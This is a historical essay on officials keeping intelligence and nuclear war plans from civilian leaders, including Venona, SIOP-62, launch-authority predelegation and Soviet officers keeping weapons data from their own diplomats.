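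MAGIC was only a shallow secret to Roosevelt, who knew that it existed and got access when he insisted. The gap probably did not deprive him of a warning of Pearl Harbor. The diplomatic messages did not reveal the movements of the Japanese fleet, and the Americans could not yet read the naval messages that did. Nobody can say what else he missed. According to the abstract of *Roosevelt, Magic, and Ultra*, the historian David Kahn searched exhaustively and found little about which decrypts reached Roosevelt during the war, and nothing about how he used them.

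The Army kept guarding MAGIC during the 1944 presidential election. The Republican candidate, Thomas Dewey, was about to charge that decrypted messages should have warned Roosevelt of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army chief of staff, George Marshall, sent Colonel Carter Clarke in civilian clothes to a hotel in Tulsa, Oklahoma, to ask Dewey not to. Clarke argued that the charge would show the Japanese how much the Americans could read, and Dewey reluctantly kept quiet, as the columnist Robert Novak recounted in the Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* (2003). The public learned of MAGIC after the war, when Marshall and others testified to a congressional committee, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Magic Was the Word for It*.

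### Venona and the one-time pad

By then Clarke had also ordered an attack on the ciphers of the Soviet Union, an American ally. Early in 1943 he feared that Stalin might make a separate peace with Hitler, and he hoped that Soviet diplomatic telegrams would give some warning. On 1 February Gene Grabeel, until recently a schoolteacher, began sorting thousands of these telegrams at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters in Virginia. *Venona*, a short history by Robert Benson of the National Security Agency (NSA), follows the project, which got that name only in 1961, to its end in 1980.

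Soviet clerks disguised each message twice. Cecil Phillips, one of the codebreakers, explains the method in *Venona*, a collection edited by Benson and Warner (1996). A clerk first replaced each word or common phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook. The clerk then added a key to these numbers. The key was a series of random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver had. The clerk added digit by digit without carrying, so 7 plus 5 gave 2. The receiver subtracted the same key and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook.

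Other services added digits to code numbers. The NSA history *West Wind Clear* explains that the Japanese navy did so with its main code. The one-time pad is stronger because clerks are supposed to use each page only once.

Suppose that a codebook gives 3172 for "meeting" and 8450 for "money", and that two clerks mistakenly use the same key.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Word | meeting | money |
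| Code number | 3172 | 8450 |
| Key | 6958 | 6958 |
| Number sent | 9020 | 4308 |

An analyst who has only the first message cannot read it, even with the codebook and unlimited computing power. The number 9020 means "meeting" if the key was 6958, but "money" if it was 1670. All ten thousand possible keys are equally likely, so the analyst has no reason to prefer one word to another.

The analyst can subtract one message from the other, again digit by digit and without borrowing. For the enciphered numbers, 9020 minus 4308 is 5722, and for the original code numbers, 3172 minus 8450 is also 5722. The key cancels out because (*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the code numbers and *k* is the key.

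The analyst can now test guesses. If the first word is "meeting", whose code is 3172, the code for the second word must be 3172 minus 5722, which is 8450. If 8450 appears often in other messages, the guess is probably right, and subtracting 3172 from 9020 gives the key. A wrong guess will usually produce a number that clerks hardly ever used.

The analysts at Arlington Hall began without a codebook and did not know which messages shared a key. Only a Soviet mistake made it possible to break the messages. For a few months in early 1942, for reasons nobody has established, the Soviet cipher centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages of key and bound them into different pads, often with different page numbers. In autumn 1943 Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found signs of the duplication in telegrams about trade. A year later Phillips and his colleagues found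 that another Soviet system, which turned out to belong to the intelligence service later called the KGB, used some of the same pages. The linguist Meredith Gardner gradually reconstructed that system's codebook from the messages. In December 1946 he read a message listing scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb.

Without such a mistake, even an insider could not have decrypted the messages. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet military code clerk, defected in Ottawa in 1945 and explained his system in great detail. But he brought no pads, and Arlington Hall could not read any messages with his help, according to a once-secret internal NSA history (1995).

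The analysts eventually read parts of about 2,900 telegrams from 1940 to 1948. They found no evidence of a separate peace, but they uncovered a large Soviet espionage campaign, including agents inside the bomb project. Haynes and Klehr, in *Venona*, count 349 American citizens and residents with covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Investigators could identify fewer than half of them by name.

### The dispute of 1949

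Clarke cautiously told the FBI about the telegrams in late summer 1947, after the British had learned of them. The Army and the FBI did not bring in the CIA until 1952. They had some reason for caution, because the telegrams showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly penetrated the CIA's wartime predecessor.

Admiral Earl Stone first learned of the work in 1949, when he took over the new Armed Forces Security Agency, which now ran it. An internal FBI memorandum of 18 October, quoted by Novak, describes him as "very much disturbed". Stone thought that Truman and the CIA director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, should know what was in all the messages. Clarke, by then a general, "vehemently disagreed". They took the question to General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Stone's superior. By Clarke's account, Bradley sided with him and said he would "personally assume the responsibility"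 for telling the president, or any other official, when a message made that necessary.

Bradley's words come from an FBI official's record of what Clarke told him, and Clarke had won the argument. But the official was writing for a superior who needed to know the rules for handling the messages, and he had no obvious reason to invent any of it.

Bradley left open the possibility of telling Truman, but decided that he himself would judge when the president needed to know. Nothing in the memorandum indicates that he asked Truman about this arrangement. In Feaver's terms, Bradley, the agent, had taken over the choice of what Truman, the principal, would be told. Truman could not object without first knowing about the telegrams.

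Haynes and Klehr think Bradley was worried about White House leaks, though they admit the evidence is not entirely clear. Such a fear would have had some basis, because Lauchlin Currie, an aide to Roosevelt, had apparently told Soviet contacts in 1944 that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code.

### What Truman knew

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, chaired a commission on government secrecy in the mid-1990s. In *Secrecy* (1997), an appendix to its report, he wrote that it "would appear" that nobody had told Truman about Venona. He called this a disturbing case of secrecy giving officials power without responsibility, since the president was the person who most needed the information. FBI agents promised Moynihan that they would look into the matter but never got back to him. The bureau's staff produced a binder of 36 top-secret documents, including the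 1949 memorandum, only after he complained to its director. In a 1998 book, he wrote without qualification that Truman was "never told".

The memorandum does not show that Truman was never told, because it describes an arrangement made when he had more than three years left in office, and one that allowed Bradley to tell him later. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists also found evidence in the same group of FBI papers that some of the information had reached the White House. As he reported in *U.S. Acknowledges Cold War Covert Actions*, an assistant director informed FBI director J. Edgar Hoover in a memorandum on 16 October 1950 that the Soviet agent "Jurist" was Harry Dexter White, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury who had died in 1948. Hoover wrote on the memorandum that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, an adviser to Truman,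 for the president's information. Another FBI memorandum, from February 1951, confirms that the bureau sent the identification to the White House on 17 October "in a carefully paraphrased form".

Nobody has found the message of 17 October. In the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), Michael Warner, the agency's deputy historian, judged that the paraphrase surely left out the details of the codebreaking, because Hoover would not have risked losing access to the telegrams. Souers knew a good deal about signals intelligence and might have guessed where the information came from. But Warner had searched the Truman Library in 1996 and found no sign that the president had received the decrypts or learned that the programme existed.

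Warner doubted that Souers even passed the report about White on to Truman. Souers and Truman did not meet privately until 4 November, when Chinese troops were appearing in Korea, the Democrats faced a bad election and gunmen had just tried to kill Truman. Hoover had been sending allegations about White since 1945, and Truman had ignored them. Warner therefore thought it more likely that nobody told Truman about the messages concerning White than that he knew of them and disregarded them.

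Warner's argument about the crowded week is weak, because Souers could have raised the matter at any time in the next two years. His argument about the source is more convincing. Truman may well have heard again that White was a spy, but a paraphrase of the decrypts would have looked much like the earlier reports he distrusted.

Other letters support this distinction between the information and its source. The CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage* lists letters from Hoover to Souers in May 1950 and to another Truman aide in July. Benson and Warner cite them in connection with the Fuchs and Rosenberg atomic spy cases, which Venona had helped to open. Haynes and Klehr conclude that Truman received the substance of the telegrams through FBI, Justice Department and CIA reports, but did not know that much of it came from Soviet telegrams.

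Jerrold and Leona Schecter, writers on the Cold War, gave a very different account in 2002. As Novak summarises it, Clarke told Truman in June 1945 that codebreakers had uncovered massive Soviet espionage, and Truman replied that it sounded "like a fairy story". By this account, Bradley later kept Truman informed and told him in 1950 that Venona had identified White and Alger Hiss, a former State Department official. White House records confirm that Clarke met Truman on 4 June 1945. The rest of the account depends on Oliver Kirby, a former Army codebreaker who said he had discussed the matter with presidential aides but never with Truman.

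Kirby's story about 1945 also conflicts with the project's history. According to the NSA, nobody at Arlington Hall could read any part of a KGB telegram, or even tell that it came from the KGB, until 1946. Clarke may have told Truman that the Army was working on Soviet ciphers, but he could hardly have described a spy network that the codebreakers had not yet found in the telegrams. Kirby's claim about Bradley in 1950 is harder to dismiss because the 1949 arrangement allowed for such a briefing, but no document supports it.

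### What Soviet intelligence knew

Soviet intelligence had probably learned of the breakthrough by the time Stone proposed telling Truman. William Weisband, a Soviet agent who had joined the Army's codebreaking service in 1942, worked with the Russian section from 1945. Benson and Warner believe he could have reported by 1947 that the Americans were reading KGB messages. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, arrived in Washington as a liaison officer in autumn 1949, around the time of Bradley's decision. He regularly received translations of the messages, and his warnings helped the KGB protect some of its agents.

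The Soviets could not protect the vulnerable telegrams, because they had already sent nearly all of them and the Army had copies. This weakens the usual case for secrecy. If MAGIC had leaked in 1941, Japan could have changed its machine and stopped the Americans from reading new messages. A leak about Venona in 1949 might have warned suspects or made Moscow check its other ciphers, but it could not have made the old telegrams unreadable. However, Clarke and Bradley did not know that Moscow had been warned. The FBI received its first allegation against Weisband in 1950, and his agency suspended him that May.

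### Truman's "red herring"

In the summer of 1948 Elizabeth Bentley and Whittaker Chambers, both former Soviet agents, repeated before Congress their charges of espionage and secret Communism in the government. Chambers named Hiss and White. Truman dismissed the charges as a "red herring", and in a private 1953 note he called the two witnesses "a crook and a louse". In his 1956 memoirs he still wrote that the security agencies had kept the country "almost totally free of sabotage and espionage" during the war. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, judges that soon after the war there were few, if any, important American defence secrets the Soviets had not reached.

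Moynihan told Novak that the information would have spared the Democrats the embarrassment of defending Hiss and spared the country McCarthyism. Haynes and Klehr think the information would have stopped Truman's aides from considering a campaign to discredit Bentley and prosecute Chambers for perjury.

The dates make these claims less certain. The FBI first matched members of Bentley's network to names in the telegrams in November 1948, and it identified Hiss and White only in 1950. When Truman made his remark, nobody could have shown him a telegram that proved Chambers right about either man. Clarke could have told him that Soviet espionage was real and extensive, which might have made him more careful. But McCarthy was already making his accusations by the time the FBI had identified Hiss.

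Truman did act on the problem in March 1947, when he ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, partly to head off harsher Republican measures. Even if he had been fully informed, he would still have had to choose between defending his position in public and protecting the source. Prosecutors faced the same choice with Theodore Hall, a physicist who had spied at Los Alamos. They never charged him, probably because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking.

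By 1956 the FBI also had a political reason for silence. An internal memorandum quoted by Aftergood warned that disclosure in an election year would put the bureau "right in the middle of a violent political war". It predicted that the Republicans would use the messages against the Democrats, and that the Democrats would probably accuse the FBI of withholding them from the proper officials while the Democrats were in power. Aftergood contrasted this political motive with the general tendency toward secrecy that Weber described. The government released the first translations in July 1995, more than 22 years after Truman's death.

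## American nuclear war plans and civilian leaders, 1945–1991

After Hiroshima, every American president knew that the bomb existed, and from August 1945, when Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing, presidents claimed the right to decide on its use. They had more difficulty finding out what would happen if they gave the order, because the details were in war plans that military officers wrote and few civilians read. A president could have sole authority over the arsenal without knowing which cities it would destroy or whether he could call off part of the attack.

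### Who held the bombs

In 1948 the armed services wanted custody of the atomic bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. On 21 July, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and two of his colleagues put their case to Truman. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, recorded Truman's reply in his diary, which is reproduced in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). Truman had called Hiroshima a military base in 1945, but he now said the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Three days later he announced that civilians would keep the weapons.

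Civilians had custody of the bombs but no part in planning their use. By early 1949 the military had a plan, TROJAN, to drop 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. A panel of officers concluded that even a perfect attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its army's ability to overrun parts of Western Europe. The panel still favoured using the bombs early because it saw no other way to do serious damage quickly.

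In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman let the military have a small number of bombs, so civilians no longer physically held all of them. He kept the sole authority to order the weapons' use. At the time, he was about to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and needed the support of other senior officers. According to Ross, Wellerstein explains the transfer as an unspoken bargain between Truman and the military. This is an inference from the timing, since an unspoken bargain leaves no document.

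Secrecy rules also kept civilian leaders from learning what the weapons would do. In the mid-1950s, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles disputed a statement that megaton bombs would cause tremendous destruction in the Soviet Union. Gerard Smith, his adviser on atomic energy, knew he was wrong but could not correct him then because others in the room lacked clearance for atomic information. Dulles learned only at a later briefing that a successful attack would cause tens of millions of Russian casualties.

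### How SIOP-62 worked

By the late 1950s the air force, the navy and the regional commanders all had nuclear weapons and separate plans for using them, often against the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) combined these plans into one attack. The first version, SIOP-62, covered fiscal year 1962 and took effect in April 1961.

In November 1958, after a briefing on a future war in which the United States attacked every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, Eisenhower said there was a "human limit" to the devastation people could endure. Eisenhower himself asked for a study of which targets would best deter an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), the study was so secret that even regular members of the committee responsible for such work did not take part. The study recommended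 an "optimum mix" of military and urban-industrial targets, which Eisenhower approved in February 1960. That August he gave the planning to a new staff at the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the air force's long-range nuclear force. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, also ran the new staff.

The planners began with more than 80,000 possible targets and cut them to 3,729 installations. One weapon could destroy several neighbouring installations, so the planners needed only 1,060 aiming points. The alert force could take off or launch with about fifteen minutes' warning, while the rest of the force needed up to fourteen hours.

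| | Alert force | Full force |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and missiles | 1,004 | 2,244 |
| Weapons | 1,685 | 3,267 |
| Soviet casualties, by the Joint Chiefs' estimate | about 80 million | about 108 million |
| Soviet and Chinese deaths, from Fred Kaplan's research | 175 million | 285 million |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, made their estimate in June 1961. They expected the full force to kill another 104 million people in China. Kaplan, a journalist and historian, took his higher figures from navy files that were briefly open in 1981. Both sets of figures are probably too low, because the planners counted mainly deaths from blast and left out deaths from fire.

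The number of weapons followed from how certain the planners wanted to be. If one weapon has a probability *p* of destroying its target, the chance that *n* weapons all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To destroy the target with probability *P*, the planners need

*n* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *p*).

If each weapon has an even chance of destroying its target, a 70 percent probability of destroying the target takes 1.7 weapons on average, 90 percent takes 3.3 and 99 percent takes 6.6. Herbert York, the Pentagon's head of research, gave Defense Secretary Robert McNamara the same proportions in February 1961, saying that lowering the required probability from 90 to 70 percent would halve the forces needed and raising it to 99 percent would double them.

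Approving a required level of assurance also meant approving a number of bombs. Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75 percent assurance that a weapon would reach each target. The plan's average was 85 percent, according to the official history that Burr (2007) published in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, and the figure for 202 aiming points was 97 percent. The damage standards were just as demanding. The planners would have assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had devastated.

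No civilian or officer had the job of deciding how many weapons were enough. The planning staff found a target for every weapon the services supplied, and the longer target list then helped justify requests for more.

The plan also made little distinction between enemies. During the Pentagon's review, General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, asked Power whether the United States could leave China out of the attack if China was not fighting. Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of it, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup said that a plan to kill millions of Chinese when it wasn't even their war was not a good plan. This exchange comes from Kaplan's book, but Shoup made the same objection in a February 1961 paper that the National Security Archive has published.

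### What Eisenhower and Kennedy heard

In November 1960 Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Nebraska to study the plan. Power's staff cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter from the president that gave him, in his words, "about as much authority as that of the secretary of defense". He reported that the plan probably involved overkill but was the best anyone could expect and should take effect. Eisenhower told his naval aide that the number of targets and the overkill "frighten the devil out of me".

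Eisenhower did not stop SIOP-62, which the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs approved on 2 December, seven weeks before he left office. He passed Kistiakowsky's criticisms to the defense secretary, who forwarded them to the Joint Chiefs on his last day in office. The army, the navy and the commander in the Pacific had similar objections, partly because fallout would endanger American troops and allies. Eisenhower therefore knew the facts and had powerful support within the military, but he had very little time to act.

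McNamara went to Nebraska two weeks after Kennedy's inauguration. The navy's representative there found his questions about probabilities "penetrating" but thought his understanding of weapons effects was weak. McNamara saw that if planners aimed four weapons at a target to be sure one arrived, several might well arrive, and he feared "fantastic" levels of fallout.

During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House aide, warned Kennedy that he knew too little about what nuclear war would involve. The option was "undefined", Schlesinger wrote in a memo quoted by The American Prospect (1994), and Kennedy was "entitled to know concretely" what such a war would mean before anyone asked him to start one. On 20 July Kennedy heard a briefing on a hypothetical war in 1963, in which a Soviet surprise attack killed between 48 and 71 million Americans outright. He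 may have made his remark to his secretary of state, "And we call ourselves the human race," after this briefing.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave the briefing on SIOP-62 itself in September, describing the forces, the targets and the timing. The text survives as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), though censors removed the charts. It lists fourteen options, which differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and so in how many weapons they could launch, but none offered a different purpose or a smaller war.

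Lemnitzer told Kennedy that he could spare most targets in Eastern Europe and rule out direct attacks on cities, but argued against doing either. He said the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it meant "grave risks". He added that because so many military targets were near cities, sparing the cities had "little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure".

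According to the surviving text, such a limited attack would cause "many millions" of casualties, but the text gives no total for the whole plan. It also warns that some Soviet weapons would hit the United States even if the Americans struck first. Three months earlier, the Joint Chiefs had estimated that an American first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet long-range nuclear force. The missing charts may have contained such figures, but a listener who heard only the text would have learned how the attack worked without learning how badly it might fail to protect Americans.

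### Ellsberg's claim about the hidden plan

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, worked on nuclear planning as a consultant to the Pentagon. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he claimed that the Joint Chiefs had long hidden the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan from civilian secretaries of defense and the White House. The plan told commanders what to prepare for.

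The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the chain of orders behind the nuclear war plan in *Strategic Weapons* (1991). By 1991, the president issued a broad directive, and the secretary of defense turned it into guidance of fewer than twenty pages. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs expanded this guidance into a nuclear annex to the Capabilities Plan, about 250 pages long, and the staff in Nebraska wrote the SIOP from the annex. A secretary who did not see the annex could not tell whether the officers had followed his guidance.

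Papers from the time confirm that Ellsberg knew the document well. In *Questions on the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan (JSCP)*, Ellsberg (1960) listed points he wanted to raise about it. The following spring he drafted a new national security policy for the Pentagon, and in *Relation of current plans and posture to proposed requirements*, Ellsberg (1961) described how the existing plans departed from that draft. A version of the draft that the Joint Chiefs declassified in 1983 is on his website as *Basic National Security Policy (BNSP)* (2017). But none of these papers shows that anyone had ordered officers to hide the plan from their civilian superiors, and that part of the claim rests mainly on Ellsberg's memoir.

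By the summer of 1961 the secretaries and the White House were no longer completely shut out, if they ever had been. In May Deputy Secretary Roswell Gilpatric sent the Joint Chiefs a memorandum, drafted by Ellsberg, in which he urged selective options and forces held in reserve. The Joint Chiefs passed it on to their commanders. The covering memo *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) shows that Carl Kaysen, an economist and White House aide, knew SIOP-62 well enough to analyse its planning factors and propose a smaller surprise attack on Soviet long-range weapons. In the September briefing Lemnitzer mentioned the Capabilities Plan to Kennedy by name, as the basic guidance for commanders' war plans.

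Ellsberg also recalled arranging for a question to go to the Joint Chiefs over Kennedy's signature. According to The Intercept (2021), the question was how many people would die if the United States carried out its plans for general nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961, which estimated deaths in the Soviet Union and China, answered a different set of questions, from former secretary of state Dean Acheson. The report does show that the Joint Chiefs gave the White House death tolls when someone there asked.

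The documents better support the weaker claim that the military kept the plans from almost everyone and that civilians needed unusual authority to see them. The planners created a special category called Extremely Sensitive Information to restrict access to the SIOP. Even a later history of the planning staff carried a warning against copying it without the staff's permission. The National Security Archive thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the SIOP itself, as opposed to a briefing on it. In Pozen's terms, the SIOP was a shallow secret to presidents and a deep one to the public. The Archive found no mention of the SIOP in the press before December 1973.

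### Permission given in advance

Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack might kill the president or cut him off before he could order a reply. In May 1957 he approved an advance authorisation for senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the long drafting of the detailed instructions. Eisenhower tightened the wording himself to keep commanders from assuming the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

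The commanders could act if the Soviet Union attacked the United States or made a major assault, even a non-nuclear one, on American forces abroad. For example, if Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks, the American commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear weapons. The permission lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

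Later presidents knew about the arrangement. Eisenhower and General Andrew Goodpaster briefed Kennedy on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office, and Goodpaster showed him the book containing the instructions. Kennedy left them in place, apparently because he did not want to overrule Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings, on a military question. Lyndon Johnson approved a similar version in March 1964.

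That autumn the Republican candidate for president, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson denied that there was any, though he had signed the instructions six months earlier. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, suggested that Johnson make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. Johnson did not correct the record, and voters and most of Congress remained unaware of the instructions.

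Even a president who had approved the instructions might not have grasped all their consequences. In a summary for Johnson, published by the National Security Archive, Bundy explained that commanders could not automatically attack Soviet territory in reply to an assault on American forces overseas. But in October 1968 Johnson's advisers told him that if he died or disappeared in an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor. Johnson, who had been president for almost five years, approved a more limited response the next day. The instructions may have changed since 1964, or Bundy's short summary may have left out the full-strike provision.

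In 1983, the historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to the arrangement. The government released the first documents about it in 1998, and part of Eisenhower's instructions was still secret in 2001.

### LeMay and the row of zeros

Two well-known stories suggest that officers could have started a nuclear war without the president's permission. One concerns General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at SAC. In 1957 he reportedly told Robert Sprague, a member of a presidential panel on defence, that he would attack first if he saw Soviet bombers massing. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay reportedly answered that it was his policy.

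The story depends on Sprague's recollection, which Kaplan published in 1983. In a top-secret speech from the same period, LeMay called for "immediate attack" on 954 targets to destroy the enemy's air power but, as Burr summarises it, the speech contains no threat to act without orders. The official war plan, SIOP-62, also included a pre-emptive attack, to be launched if the United States had warning that a Soviet attack was coming. LeMay's remark would have been insubordinate because he apparently intended to decide for himself when the warning was good enough.

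The other story comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later became a researcher at Princeton. Crews had to enter an eight-digit code to unlock a Minuteman missile before they could fire it. Blair claimed that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it, which made the lock useless. In January 2014 the Pentagon sent Congress a denial stating that the air force had never used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

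Blair (2015) replied by citing the air force's own manuals. A 1973 edition states that the code switches are set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". This alone proves little, because a lock can be left at zero and still need another number to open it. The launch checklist is better evidence because it had a step for turning the unlocking switch but none for entering a new code first. The 1978 checklist did include a step for entering the code.

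Blair's strongest document is SAC's official history for 1977. It records that SAC wanted to end the control centres' "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from them, so that one member of a crew could sleep on duty. Before the code was removed and sent with the launch order instead, crews had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. Whatever the code's digits were, this supports Blair on the point that matters for civilian control, and the air force's denial does not address it.

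Parts of Blair's wider account are less certain. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused the permissive action link, a coded lock on the weapon itself, with a system that controls the use of the missile. Blair also said that when he told McNamara about the zeros, long after McNamara had left office, McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" The survival magazine Recoil Offgrid repeats the story, but Blair is its only source. If his report is accurate, McNamara had believed for decades in a safeguard that did not work.

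### The targeting review of 1989–1991

Presidents kept asking for smaller options. The nuclear war plan SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962, offered five main forms of attack, and the first two tried to avoid cities. The plan still involved overkill, with about 80 weapons assigned to the Moscow area. Kennedy heard a briefing on it that September, though nobody has found the text of the briefing. According to the National Security Archive, their first SIOP briefing startled Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger in January 1969, days after Nixon's inauguration. They thought the options were too catastrophic to be credible threats. Nixon asked the Pentagon for limited options, but these did not become available until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

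Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan each issued guidance calling for limited options and the ability to spare cities. Burr found that the planners in Nebraska continued to plan without consulting it, because no civilians checked their work. Pentagon civilians gained some control only in the mid-1980s.

In November 1989, the month the Berlin Wall fell, the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered a full review of the nuclear war plan, which a small team of senior Pentagon civilians carried out. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that the team cut well over 1,000 of about 8,500 targets, many of them in Eastern European countries that were no longer enemies. Others had been doubtful from the start, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts. A former senior official complained that the planners seemed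 to have aimed at "almost every telephone pole". The team also relaxed rules that put four or more weapons on one target.

The GAO gave a more reassuring account in the same year, reporting that civilians in the secretary's office regularly oversaw the plan. But its auditors relied on what officials told them. They had no access to the policy documents or the details of the plan, so they could not verify that planners turned guidance into targets the way officials described.

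One could conclude that the military hid very little and that presidents did not pay attention. Eisenhower commissioned the study behind SIOP-62 and approved its main idea. Kennedy heard at least three briefings on nuclear war and the plans for it in fourteen months. McNamara saw the overkill almost at once, but he accepted a new plan that preserved it and did not press for another thorough revision. Carter and Reagan could have sent someone to Nebraska to examine the plans, with a letter like the one Kistiakowsky carried.

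This reading is largely right about presidents' access to the plan, but that access was hard to use. Officers who had written the plan also chose what to put in the briefings, and Kennedy's briefing included arguments against changing it. To check their work, he needed people with the clearance, the technical knowledge and several months to spend on it, and the secrecy rules kept such people scarce. Presidents could override those rules, as Eisenhower did once, but afterwards they mostly issued new guidance and assumed the planners would follow it.

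Cheney's review worked partly because he was willing to spend time on the details. Military leaders had requested it, and one of them told the Los Angeles Times that the nuclear forces had "grown almost mindlessly". General Lee Butler, who had pushed for the review and then took over SAC, promised Congress that he would examine every target himself.

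## Soviet weapons concealed from diplomats and from Gorbachev, 1969–1992

Soviet diplomats who negotiated over nuclear weapons in the 1970s often learned about their own country's missiles from the American negotiators. At best, they could ask a friend in the General Staff, the central command of the armed forces, and promise not to repeat the answer. American presidents also had trouble checking their officers' war plans, but they could send a scientist to Nebraska with a letter to examine the plans.

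The Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, had final authority over defence and foreign policy, and the Soviet parliament approved its decisions only symbolically. But the Politburo depended on the armed forces for its facts. Wolfe (1977) told a congressional subcommittee, in *The Military Dimension in the Making of Soviet Foreign and Defense Policy*, that the Soviet defence ministry had no layer of civilian officials with authority over the officers. The party's central staff had no department for general military policy. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, had no known expert on weapons technology among his personal aides.

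### General Ogarkov's request

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation. General Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the General Staff, was its senior officer. According to a much-repeated story, Ogarkov asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians.

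The earliest known source is *Cold Dawn* (1973), a history of the talks by the journalist John Newhouse. In a passage Wolfe quotes, Ogarkov took an American delegate aside. He said the Americans had no reason to tell the Soviet delegation's civilians what they knew about Russian military matters, because such information was "strictly the affair of the military".

The political scientist Graham Allison (1974), in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, described the incident that led to the request. At a formal session, Semenov became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, although the SS-9 was enormous and the Minuteman rather small. Ogarkov broke with Russian protocol by interrupting Semenov, his own chairman, to correct him.

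Allison also quoted Ogarkov as saying that "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". This wording differs from Newhouse's, and Allison gave no source for it, so neither version is reliable for Ogarkov's exact words. Newhouse does not name the American delegate in his passage, and the story probably reached print through that delegate or one of his colleagues.

Ogarkov's American counterpart was General Royal Allison of the air force. In an interview for WGBH's *Strategic Arms Limitation*, Allison talked at length about Ogarkov without mentioning the request, though Ogarkov could have made it to another delegate. Allison did remember how secretive the Soviet officers were. A young captain on his staff asked a Soviet officer what his side called its missiles, and the officer said they had no names. When the captain asked how his friends knew which missile he meant, the officer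 looked up at the sky and said that they knew.

Other evidence makes the request plausible. Wolfe reported that Semenov and his civilian colleagues knew so little about Soviet weapons that the Americans often had to supply the data to keep the talks moving. An officer who wanted to keep civilians uninformed would have had good reason to object to this. Because the Americans already had the information, some Western observers thought Soviet officers were protecting their privileged place in decision-making.

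The American delegates also complained that information was kept from them. From about the spring of 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated separately with the Soviet ambassador in Washington. General Allison and his colleagues knew of these talks but not what was said in them, and they assumed that the Soviet delegates knew everything. Although Kissinger hid this negotiation from them, they did have the facts about American weapons.

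### What Dobrynin knew

That ambassador was Anatoly Dobrynin, who served in Washington from 1962 to 1986. In May 1994 he spoke at a conference of former American and Soviet officials in the state of Georgia, transcribed in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994). Dobrynin said that everything he and his friends in the Foreign Ministry knew about nuclear war came from American sources. He recalled that the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear arms at any point in the talks, but waited for the American figure and then accepted it or adjusted it slightly.

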